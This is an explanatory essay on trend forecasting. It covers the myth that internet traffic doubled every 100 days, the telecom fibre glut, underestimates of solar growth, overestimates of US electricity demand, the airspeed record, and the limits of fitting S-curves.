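Odlyzko later traced the figure from the Commerce Department to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, and from there to Mike O'Dell of UUNET (Odlyzko, 2010, in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers). Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, point out that Inktomi had used no data from after 1996. The gap mattered because the claim had been almost true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about 100-fold, doubling every 110 days. Web browsers had become easy enough for ordinary people to use, and subscribers to older online services such as AOL were moving onto the internet. The spurt was over by 1997, a year before the Commerce Department published the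 figure.

People also confused traffic with capacity. From 1997 on, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly describing how fast UUNET's own links grew, but the press took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. According to a second message from Odlyzko, an engineer at a 1998 conference asked Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

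### What Coffman and Odlyzko measured

Until early 1995 the National Science Foundation paid for the main US backbone and measured its traffic, which rose from 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) a month in December 1990 to 16.3 in December 1994, almost exactly doubling each year. Private companies then took over, and most kept their figures secret. Kerry Coffman, also of AT&T Labs, and Odlyzko therefore estimated the traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways.

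- **Home users.** About 20 million accounts were online for 25 hours a month each, and received some 5,000 bits a second while connected. That comes to about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so total traffic had to be at least 2,000.
- **Exchange points.** Public exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another, carried 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all backbone traffic never left its own network and that 40% of the rest crossed private connections. The public exchanges then saw 30% of the total, which makes the total 4,000.
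- **One large carrier.** MCI reported 170 terabytes a week, or about 740 a month, and observers put its share of backbone traffic at 20% to 30%. That gives 2,500 to 3,700.

The guesses about shares could easily be wrong, but the methods don't depend on the same guesses, and their results agree to within about a factor of two. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the series to 2000, and *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) added 2001. The last column of the table applies the 100-day claim to the 1996 estimate.

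| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | With a doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" loosely, for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling each year. Both uncertainties are far too small to account for a gap that had reached a factor of more than 6,000 by 2001.

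They also looked at universities and research networks that already had good connections, so that new customers would not inflate the growth rate. Traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, rose by 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic jumped briefly and then went back to growing at its usual rate.

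People could easily see insatiable demand in such figures, as the example of the British academic network JANET shows. In May 1998 JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity to 90 megabits a second and announced in a press release that afternoon use already exceeded 80. But the daily records show that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that the busier direction of the link was running at under 40% of capacity.

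People could have doubted the claim even without these records. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If that had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, 500 million users would each have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

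Many engineers at the large networks knew that traffic was growing more slowly than claimed. In 2010 Odlyzko asked veterans of the period why they had kept quiet, and Young (2010), in *off-topic*, reproduces his summary of the answers. Managers at one company, Genuity, feared that if they published a lower growth rate, customers would think the company was losing market share. Others did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, or found the claim useful when they asked for a bigger budget. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, and its managers had not heard of the research that AT&T Labs had published on traffic growth.

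### The fibre glut

According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), the telecommunications boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation. Companies raced to build national networks, each expecting to win a large share of an enormous market. In Washington, D.C., they dug up the streets so often to lay cable alongside their competitors' that the mayor imposed a moratorium (Gerena, *Beyond the Turmoil*). Meanwhile, engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data, so companies could multiply capacity without digging.

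In 2000 investors realised how little traffic these networks carried. The price of a year's lease on a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002. Global Crossing and Williams Communications, among others, went bankrupt. One analyst estimated that traffic used only 5% to 15% of the backbones' installed capacity, according to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*.

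How much of this was physical overbuilding is disputed. Carriers often swapped fibre or leased it to one another, so the same cable could appear in several companies' networks. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the miles each carrier owned from those it shared, and concludes that the excess came from the swaps and leases. That may be true of the routes, but it doesn't explain why so little of the fibre along them was used. Odlyzko's impression is that carriers never used much of it because better fibre came on the market, though they pulled some of the new fibre through the empty ducts (Odlyzko, 2023, in *Re*).

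Internet traffic was growing about as fast in 2000 as in 1997, so a slowdown in growth did not cause the crash. Traffic at Telstra, Australia's main carrier, doubled almost exactly each year throughout this period. Investors lost money because they had misjudged how long traffic took to double.

### Growth since 2001

Coffman and Odlyzko proposed a "Moore's law" for data traffic, with volume naturally doubling each year, and thought there were reasonable arguments that this would last until 2010. Some analysts more accurately expected growth to fall to 50% a year by about 2005. In 2008 Odlyzko estimated growth at 50% to 60%, according to the blog post *How fast is Internet traffic growing?* (2008), which criticizes him for relying only on public data. Coffman and Odlyzko also thought streaming was unlikely to dominate. Growth slowed even though streaming came to make up most traffic.

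Mobile networks started later, and their traffic growth also slowed later. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment, estimates that the world's mobile traffic grew by 79% in the year to the third quarter of 2018, when cheap data plans were spreading in Asia. Growth in the year to the third quarter was 38% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The doubling time therefore rose from 14 months in 2018 to almost four years in 2025.

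Growth is slower still on fixed connections, the cables that serve homes and offices. OpenVault, which measures usage for broadband companies, reported that the average US subscriber used 344 gigabytes a month at the end of 2019 and 698 at the end of 2024. More than a third of that increase came in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home and usage rose by 40%. Usage rose by 11% in 2021 and by about 9% in each of the next three years. TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks cables, found that internet capacity between countries grew by 35% in 2020 and by 22% in 2024. Capacity can grow faster than traffic, as it did in the 1990s, and these figures exclude the private networks of companies such as Google and Meta.

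### Why demand slows

Traffic from people is the product of three quantities:

traffic = people online × hours each spends × data per hour

Coffman and Odlyzko noted in 2001 that the number of subscribers can't double once more than half the population has signed up. About three-quarters of the world's people are now online. Connecting everyone else would raise the number of users by a third, which is less than half a doubling. Many existing users, however, still have slow or expensive connections.

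The hours people can spend online are also limited. Early customers who switched from a modem to broadband spent 50% to 100% more time online and downloaded five to ten times as much, but a household makes that switch only once.

That leaves data per hour, which for most people now depends on video quality. A high-definition stream takes roughly 5 megabits a second and an ultra-high-definition (4K) stream about 15. But a person with normal eyesight can't make out the individual pixels of a high-definition picture on a 55-inch television from more than about 2.2 metres away, and the difference between high definition and 4K is even harder to see on a phone. Better compression also keeps reducing the data required for a given picture.

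By a rough calculation, American home internet use could almost triple before everyone was watching 4K video for four hours a day. That much video would take about 810 gigabytes a month per person. The average subscriber uses 698 gigabytes, shared by a household of about two and a half people, which is about 280 gigabytes each. At 9% growth a year, use per person would reach 810 gigabytes in about twelve years. This isn't a firm ceiling, since people may find other uses for a connection, but it is much lower than any limit set by the cables. In 2024 a team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology sent 402 terabits a second through a single standard fibre, enough for 27 million 4K streams.

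William Webb, a British engineer and former director at the telecoms regulator Ofcom, took the argument furthest. In his book *The End of Telecoms History* (2024) he predicted that growth in data use would fall to about zero by around 2027. Growth in mobile data use fell by 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, in line with his prediction. But in 2025 it was 20%, hardly lower than the year before, when the earlier pace of decline would have brought it to about 12%. Growth in American fixed usage has also settled, at 9%. Webb seems right about the cause of the slowdown, but growth at these rates in 2025 makes a plateau by 2027 unlikely.

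The equipment maker Nokia forecast in 2023 that internet traffic would grow by 22% to 25% a year until 2030, partly because of AI and virtual reality. Chatbots can add little to that growth, because text uses so little data. A 500-word reply takes about 3 kilobytes, so one minute of high-definition video uses as much data as about 12,000 replies. AI-generated video mostly competes with other video for the same viewing hours.

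AI could raise traffic much more if people streamed video to machines. A pair of camera glasses that streamed high-definition video to an AI assistant for eight hours a day would send 540 gigabytes a month, about twice what the average American now uses at home. Nobody would have to watch the video, so the limit on viewing hours would not apply. This is the best argument against a plateau, but it depends on a product that few people use this way yet, and the mobile and fixed figures showed no acceleration up to 2025.

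### Data created and data kept

Estimates of the world's data grow faster than its internet traffic and are less reliable. The best known come from the market-research firm IDC, which adds up the data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume each year. It put the total for 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The total includes copies as well as originals, so if a thousand people stream the same film, each temporary copy adds to it.

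IDC estimated that less than 2% of the data created in 2020, or at most 1.3 zettabytes, was kept into 2021. Security cameras, for example, record over old footage, and a phone deletes a streamed video as it plays. All the storage devices in the world could hold only 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a tenth of what IDC counted as created that year. IDC expected this capacity to grow by 19% a year and data creation by 23%.

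Nobody can observe the total directly, so IDC estimates it from the number of devices in use and assumptions about how much data each one handles. A change in those assumptions can look like growth. In 2012 IDC forecast 40 zettabytes for 2020, and its later estimate for that year was 60% higher. Data may have grown faster than forecast, or IDC may have changed how it counts, and the totals alone don't show which. Companies that sell storage, EMC in 2012 and Seagate in 2018, paid for the reports that made these forecasts famous. The totals also don't measure how much text is available for training AI models, since most of the bytes are video and other recordings.

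Storage sales are better evidence of how much data is kept, because companies have to buy storage to keep data. Manufacturers shipped about one zettabyte of hard-disk capacity in 2020, some of which replaced old disks. How much data people keep depends more on the price of disks and the value of the data than on how much their devices can produce.

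## Solar power, electricity demand and airspeed: forecasts wrong in both directions

Telecommunications companies lost money in 2000 because they extended a growth rate that had already ended. American electric utilities had made the same mistake in the 1970s. Forecasters of solar power have mostly made the opposite mistake, predicting for about twenty years that growth was about to stop. The airspeed record stopped rising in 1976, though rocket aircraft had already flown twice as fast.

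### Solar forecasts and what the world installed

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted its projections of how much solar capacity the world would add each year against the amounts actually added. His graph used 13 of the previous 16 years' editions, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). Actual additions rose steeply, but every edition since 2002 projected that they would hardly grow or would shrink.

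In early 2016 the agency expected the world to add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling out from 2017, ScienceAlert reported. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in full sun.) Two years later its central scenario showed additions declining to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The table shows the actual additions, with rounded figures up to 2022.

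| Year | Solar capacity added (gigawatts) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 | 50% |
| 2017 | 100 | 33% |
| 2018 | 105 | 5% |
| 2019 | 115 | 10% |
| 2020 | 140 | 22% |
| 2021 | 170 | 21% |
| 2022 | 244 | 44% |
| 2023 | 452 | 85% |
| 2024 | 595 | 32% |
| 2025 | 664 | 12% |

The world added more than 2,600 gigawatts of solar capacity in this decade, compared with the 500 it would have added at 50 gigawatts a year. Scott Alexander writes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, but the rate has varied from 5% to 85%. In 2018 and 2019, a forecaster could reasonably have thought that the growth curve had started to flatten.

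Even if yearly additions stay flat, total solar capacity keeps growing in a straight line. In the 2026 *Outlook*, additions stay near 600 gigawatts a year until 2040, yet solar output more than triples by 2035, from 2,723 to 9,381 terawatt-hours, if governments carry out their announced policies, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). If solar instead follows a logistic curve, yearly additions peak when capacity is halfway to its ceiling, so capacity can only double after the peak. A peak at the end of 2015, when the world had about 230 gigawatts, would have implied a ceiling of about 460 gigawatts, which the world passed in 2018.

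### Why the projections kept flattening

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey looked for the cause in the agency's policy assumptions. Its central scenario at the time assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, renewing them as they expired. In a second scenario the policies lapsed, and in a third governments adopted more aggressive ones. In the 2017 edition, renewing the policies almost doubled yearly solar additions by 2040 compared with letting them lapse, and the aggressive policies roughly doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar power.

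That leaves out cost. Each time cumulative production of solar panels has doubled, their cost per unit has fallen by 20% to 25%. If additions had stayed at 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years after 2018, when the world had about 500 gigawatts, the total would have risen fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and panels would have become 40% to 49% cheaper. Buyers would presumably want more panels per year at those prices. Koomey also found the assumption about policy inconsistent. If subsidies had produced exponential growth for a decade, renewing them should have produced more of it.

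He suspected that the agency's model also capped the share of power that could come from wind and sun, to reflect the difficulty of running a grid on them. He had found three layers of such caps in a US government model, and they kept wind power out even when his team added a high carbon tax. He was only guessing that the IEA's model had one, and such a cap shouldn't stop growth in the first year of a projection.

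The agency maintains that its scenarios show where a given set of policies leads and are not forecasts, so a scenario isn't wrong if governments later adopt stronger policies. In the November 2026 blog post *Predicting Solar*, Cremieux objects that the scenarios always look like a forecast that next year will be like this year. The agency also publishes actual forecasts, and those were too low as well. In May 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% from six months earlier (Evans 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*).

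So the defence explains some of the gap but not most of it. But most independent market researchers also forecast solar too low, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth*. A peer-reviewed study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, covered by pv magazine, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Total demand changes by a few percent a year, so assuming that next year will resemble this one causes little error.

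### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

Solar growth slowed to 12% in 2025, and the industry association SolarPower Europe expected additions to shrink by 8% in 2026, to 612 gigawatts, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). By October the research firm BloombergNEF expected 584 gigawatts, 10.8% less than it counted for 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Cremieux gives the IEA's figure as 547 gigawatts and estimates 515. BloombergNEF's records, which go back to 2000, show no earlier decline.

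Most of the fall comes from China, which installed 57% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. It added 110.8 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, down from 240.3 a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). Developers had hurried to connect their projects before the government replaced fixed prices for solar power with compulsory auctions.

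The rush therefore moved some installations from 2026 into 2025. Averaging the two years removes this effect. The average is 638 gigawatts on SolarPower Europe's figures, only 7% above 2024, so growth would have slowed sharply even without the rush. Manufacturers had built capacity for much higher demand. More than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money, and over 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024, according to the IEA figures in Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

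Analysts disagree about whether this dip marks a lasting slowdown in solar growth. BloombergNEF blames both policy and saturation in major markets, and says the industry is entering a "low-growth phase", according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). The analytics firm GlobalData, quoted in pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), attributes the dip to policy in a few large countries. SolarPower Europe expects a new record of 864 gigawatts in 2030. Cremieux's model gives 780 to 940 gigawatts for that year, with a one-in-five chance of 600 or less.

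Solar panels supply about 9% of the world's electricity, but 27% of Hungary's and 25% of Chile's, and both countries' shares are still rising by two to three percentage points a year. This is evidence against a worldwide ceiling near 9%. But panels in one region all produce electricity at the same hours, so further growth depends increasingly on batteries and grids.

### American electricity demand

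For two decades after 1950, the electricity industry could forecast demand well by extending the past trend. American consumption doubled about every nine years as household appliances, and then air conditioning, spread. The growth rates below come from Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Decade | Growth per year | Doubling time |
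|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8.5% | 8.5 years |
| 1960s | 7.4% | 10 years |
| 1970s | 4.2% | 17 years |
| 1980s | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 1990s | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2000s | 0.8% | 87 years |
| 2010s | 0.2% | 350 years |

A forecast that extended the 1960s growth rate from 1970 to 1990 would have predicted a 4.2-fold rise in electricity consumption. Consumption doubled, so the forecast for 1990 would have been about twice the actual level.

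The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that oversees grid reliability, began publishing electric utilities' combined ten-year forecasts in 1974. The first forecast had peak demand growing by about 7.5% a year. Actual growth over the decade was under 3% a year, so the forecast for the final year was roughly 50% too high. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, note that the industry cut its projected growth rate every year and its forecasts were still too high. On a graph, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan above the line of actual demand. Hoekstra's solar graph shows the reverse, with the forecasts below the line of actual growth.

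A large power station took about ten years to plan and build, so utilities had to commit money long before they could check the forecast. They eventually cancelled more than 100 of the roughly 250 nuclear reactors they had ordered, along with many coal plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-west, started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal default in American history. Besides weak demand, the cancellations had other causes: interest rates and construction costs had soared, and regulators demanded expensive changes after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

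### Why demand stopped doubling

Cheaper power had caused part of the earlier growth. Through the 1950s and 1960s utilities built ever larger and more efficient plants, and the price of electricity fell steadily after inflation. A simple model separates this from the growth of the economy:

growth in demand ≈ *a* × growth in income − *b* × growth in price

Suppose that *a* and *b* both equal 1. If incomes grow by 4% a year and the price falls by 3%, demand grows by 7%. If the price stops falling, demand grows by only 4%, and its doubling time rises from ten years to almost eighteen. In the 1970s the price started to rise, because fuel cost more after the oil embargo of 1973 and new plants were no longer more efficient than old ones. Incomes also grew more slowly. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical report on the forecasts of 1974 to 1983, gives both causes but leaves open whether the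 utilities had expected the higher prices to be temporary or had underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

The slowdown lasted for decades partly because customers can't respond at once. They use less power mainly when they replace a machine. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1970s and around 500 by 2001. Compact fluorescent bulbs and then LEDs also cut the electricity used for lighting. Factories began to generate more of their own power, which reduced what utilities sold, according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The economy was also shifting from steel and aluminium towards services, which need less electricity per dollar of output. And buying a first air conditioner adds to a household's demand only once.

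World demand followed a similar course. In the 1950s the United Nations forecast demand for 1975 and 2000, assuming growth of more than 7% a year up to 1975. The forecast was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Assuming exponential growth gave a fairly accurate forecast for about twenty years, and that record would not have shown that the forecast was about to fail.

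Around 2000 NERC faced the opposite complaint, because demand had been growing faster than it expected. Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reported that some power companies expected growth of 3% a year or more. NERC kept its ten-year forecast at 1.9%. Growth over the 2000s was 0.8%, so even this forecast was too high. Demand has since begun to rise faster again, largely because of data centres.

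### The airspeed record

The speed record for aircraft is a clear case of stacked S-curves. The table lists some of the aircraft that held it.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston | 41 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | piston | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | turbojet | 1,822 |
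| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | turbojet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | turbojet | 3,530 |

Piston engines and propellers raised the airspeed record 17-fold in 28 years, then by only 6% in the next five. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, the tips of its propeller blades exceed that speed because they are spinning as well as moving forward. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste the engine's power. Turbojets, which compress air with spinning blades inside the engine and burn fuel in it, don't need a propeller. They more than quadrupled the record by 1965, then added another 6% in eleven years.

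Scott Alexander uses this record as his example of technologies replacing one another, and says that the last of them, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. The world air sports federation (FAI) entry *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists a speed of 3,529.56 km/h on 28 July 1976 and classes the aircraft's J58 engines as turbojets. A ramjet has no compressor and uses its forward speed to compress the incoming air. The confusion probably arose because the J58, at high speed, sent some air around its core and straight to the afterburner, which is partly how a ramjet works.

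The limit that the SR-71 reached was heat. In FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016), an interview, the pilot explains that he could fly faster than the design speed of Mach 3.2 (3.2 times the speed of sound) only until the compressor temperature reached 427°C. He got there at about Mach 3.29. Basic physics gives almost exactly that number. When an engine slows the oncoming air, the air heats up to

*T*₀ = *T*(1 + 0.2*M*²)

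- *T* is the temperature of the air outside, measured from absolute zero.
- *M* is the Mach number.
- *T*₀ is the temperature of the air once it has slowed down.

At the record altitude of 80,600 feet, the air is normally about 221 kelvin, or −52°C. At Mach 3.29, *T*₀ is about 700 kelvin, or 427°C. Because the heating grows with the square of the speed, an engine for Mach 4 would have had to withstand about 655°C.

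Aircraft with other kinds of engines have flown faster. In 1967 the X-15, a piloted American rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h, but a bomber had carried it up and dropped it, so it didn't qualify for a record that requires taking off from the ground. In 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A flew at almost Mach 10 with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air flowing through the engine stays supersonic.

Nobody has paid for a piloted jet that would beat the SR-71. Lockheed built only 32 Blackbirds, and Joersz recalls that some people always thought them too expensive to fly. The Air Force attempted the records partly to keep the aircraft in the public eye. It ruled out a flight around the world, probably because burning so much fuel during a fuel crisis would have looked bad. Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds* recounts that the Soviet Union held the record over a 1,000-kilometre closed course from 1967 until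 another SR-71 crew beat it by 13% the day before Joersz's official flight. The Soviets never responded with a faster aircraft. Satellites could photograph the same targets without risking a pilot, missiles could deliver warheads faster, and airlines had found that most passengers preferred low fares to speed.

### What people could have known at the time

Airspeed was the easiest of the three to forecast. An engineer in the mid-1960s who knew the J58 engine's temperature limit could have calculated the top speed of an aircraft it powered to within a few percent. There were also public signs that nobody would buy a successor. The US government had given up its plan for a fleet of Mach 3 bombers in 1961, and Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Whether a new military need would arise was harder to judge, and a forecaster could only have given it a low probability.

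In 1974 the utilities knew that electricity prices had begun to rise and that falling prices had supported the old trend, but they could not know how long the rise would last. By about 1978 they had cut their forecast several years in a row. This was evidence that they were adjusting too slowly, since an unbiased forecast should be too low about as often as it is too high. They also had reasons to forecast high, because the public blamed them for blackouts and regulators often let them charge customers for plants that turned out to be unnecessary. A utility unsure of demand could have reduced its risk by ordering smaller plants that took less time to build.

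By about 2010, the IEA could have drawn the same warning from its own past forecasts, which had all been too low, and the relation between panel production and cost was already well known. But it could not have found a better estimate of the ceiling. Cremieux fitted S-curves to solar's share of electricity across countries and got a ceiling of 6% with 2015 data, 9% with 2020 data and 22% with today's. Each time, the leading country was already above the ceiling. Adding such a ceiling to a trend would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse.

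Extrapolating the trend worked badly for 2026. It gave 772 gigawatts of new solar capacity, and in early 2025 BloombergNEF expected 753. The IEA's 2025 forecast that additions would drop to a little over 500 gigawatts, reported in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, was much closer. China had announced its new pricing rules by then, so it was foreseeable that developers would rush to finish projects early and then slow down.

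## How forecasters judge whether a trend will bend

Cremieux's estimate of the ceiling for solar power rose from 6% of electricity to 22% with about ten more years of data. Estimates from S-curves often move like this because early data contain very little information about the ceiling. Forecasters can also judge whether a trend will bend by extending it with a measured margin of error, using its age as a guide to its remaining life, or working out which of its inputs will run short first.

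### Fitting an S-curve

Technology forecasters use S-curves more than any other growth curve, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). The forecaster picks a formula, such as the logistic curve, and a computer finds the growth rate, ceiling and inflection point that best fit the data. The fitted curve often matches the past very well. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain why it can still be useless as a forecast.

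They replace the bracket in the logistic equation, 1 − *y*/*L*, with a general damping term *H*, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling:

*y*′ = *k* × *H*(*y*) × *y*

Here *k* is still the initial growth rate. Damping need not set in at once, as it does on a logistic curve, and their example is

*H*(*y*) = min(1, 2 − 2*y*/*L*)

which means whichever of the two values is smaller. Until *y* reaches half the ceiling *L*, the second value is above 1, so *H* equals 1 and growth is purely exponential. After that, *H* falls in a straight line to 0. The table applies this rule to a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

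| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 96 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 100 | 807 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 100 | 985 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 100 | 999 | 9,150 |

In year 5 nobody could tell these curves apart, even with unlimited perfect measurements, although their ceilings differ by a factor of 100.

A true logistic curve is easier in principle, since three exact measurements determine all of it. But real measurements contain noise, and early in the curve a little noise hugely changes the estimated ceiling. Early data help to estimate the growth rate but hardly help with the ceiling, and after the inflection point this reverses. The forecaster also has to assume that the curve is logistic. If it isn't, the computer still returns a precise ceiling, which Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".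 The two most popular formulas also give different ceilings. A logistic curve has its inflection point at 50% of the ceiling and a Gompertz curve at 37%, so even if growth were known to be at its fastest today, the ceiling would be 2 times today's level on a logistic curve and 2.7 times on a Gompertz curve.

Two simulated epidemics show how ordinary mathematics can produce trends that match at first and then diverge. In both, a small group makes up 10% of the population. In the first, 30% of the small group and 80% of everyone else are immune, and people become infectious after a day. In the second, 10% of the small group and nobody else is immune, but people outside the group take ten days to become infectious. The two case counts are the same for about 18 days and then separate sharply. At most 25% of the population can catch the disease in the first epidemic, compared with 99% in the second.

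### Why the bend always seems to be near

Fits to incomplete data tend to place the inflection point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to another simulated epidemic at successive dates, and the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived, around day 20. This is probably because a chance dip in the latest figures looks like the start of a slowdown, and a logistic curve slows visibly only when its inflection point is near. Because a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, such a fit also puts the ceiling at about twice the present level.

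Their main historical example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. He was right about 1970, although shale drilling later took American output above that peak. World production kept rising, despite a growing number of predictions that it was about to fall. Not all of these predictions came from S-curves, but oil forecasters repeatedly got the date wrong even though they had plenty of data and a good reason to expect a ceiling, since oil is finite.

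Forecasters had less time to learn during COVID-19. A peer-reviewed article from July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Logistic curves fit the early Chinese outbreaks well, but only in retrospect. Part of the July forecast's error came from new waves of infection, which governments failed to contain and which a curve with a single rise can't represent.

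These examples were not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how often S-curve forecasts fail. Astral Codex Ten adds the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and a Wharton team that fitted an S-curve to AI capability data in early 2026, shortly before new models exceeded it.

### When an S-curve can be trusted

The best remedy is to estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and in a simple epidemic model where each case infects *R* others, herd immunity begins once a share 1 − 1/*R* of the population has had the disease. If *R* is 3, that share is two-thirds. But *R* is also uncertain in the first weeks of a new disease, when people most need the forecast.

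If growth has passed its inflection point and the curve is symmetrical, forecasters can work out the ceiling because the second half of the curve mirrors the first. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow early and steeply. Modis has proposed fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

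They also tested whether it helps to know the growth rate in advance. They estimated the ceiling of a curve 500 times from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been exactly 1. The estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14.

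Waiting for more data makes a fitted S-curve more reliable but less useful, because most of the growth is over by the time the data show the ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) makes this point and proposes using neural networks instead. Sandberg and colleagues expect neural networks to have the same difficulty unless they are trained on a vast amount of data, because the information needed to predict the ceiling is still in the future.

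The best evidence in favour of S-curves comes from forecasters who drew on the histories of other technologies. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had remarkably similar shapes. They then used a flexible S-curve to forecast from various points in the past. The forecasts beat popular alternatives and were typically within a factor of two, even when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level and the forecast ran decades ahead. A technology at 5% still has 20-fold growth to come, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two is still informative. Farmer, a member of the team, had listed "severe estimation bias" among the problems with S-curve data that an earlier version of the model was meant to handle.

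This answers part of the criticism, because the typical history of a technology is the kind of outside knowledge Sandberg's team recommends using. However, every technology in the collection leveled off, and a forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know whether it has reached 5% of its ceiling or 50%. The forecast ranges also remain wide. For the world's solar output in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% interval of 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 7 to 107 times the current level.

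### Extending the trend with error bars

A forecaster can also leave the ceiling out, extend the trend, and measure how wrong such forecasts have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the cost of technologies. Their model is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

- *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*.
- *μ* is the drift, or the average yearly change. It is negative for a technology that gets cheaper.
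- *n*ₜ is that year's random shock.

Forecasters who model cost as a random walk start from the latest cost and apply the average yearly change of the recent past. In this model, a bad year permanently shifts the starting point for later years, so errors accumulate. If they instead fitted a straight line through all the data, they would treat a bad year as a temporary departure and expect cost to return to the trend soon.

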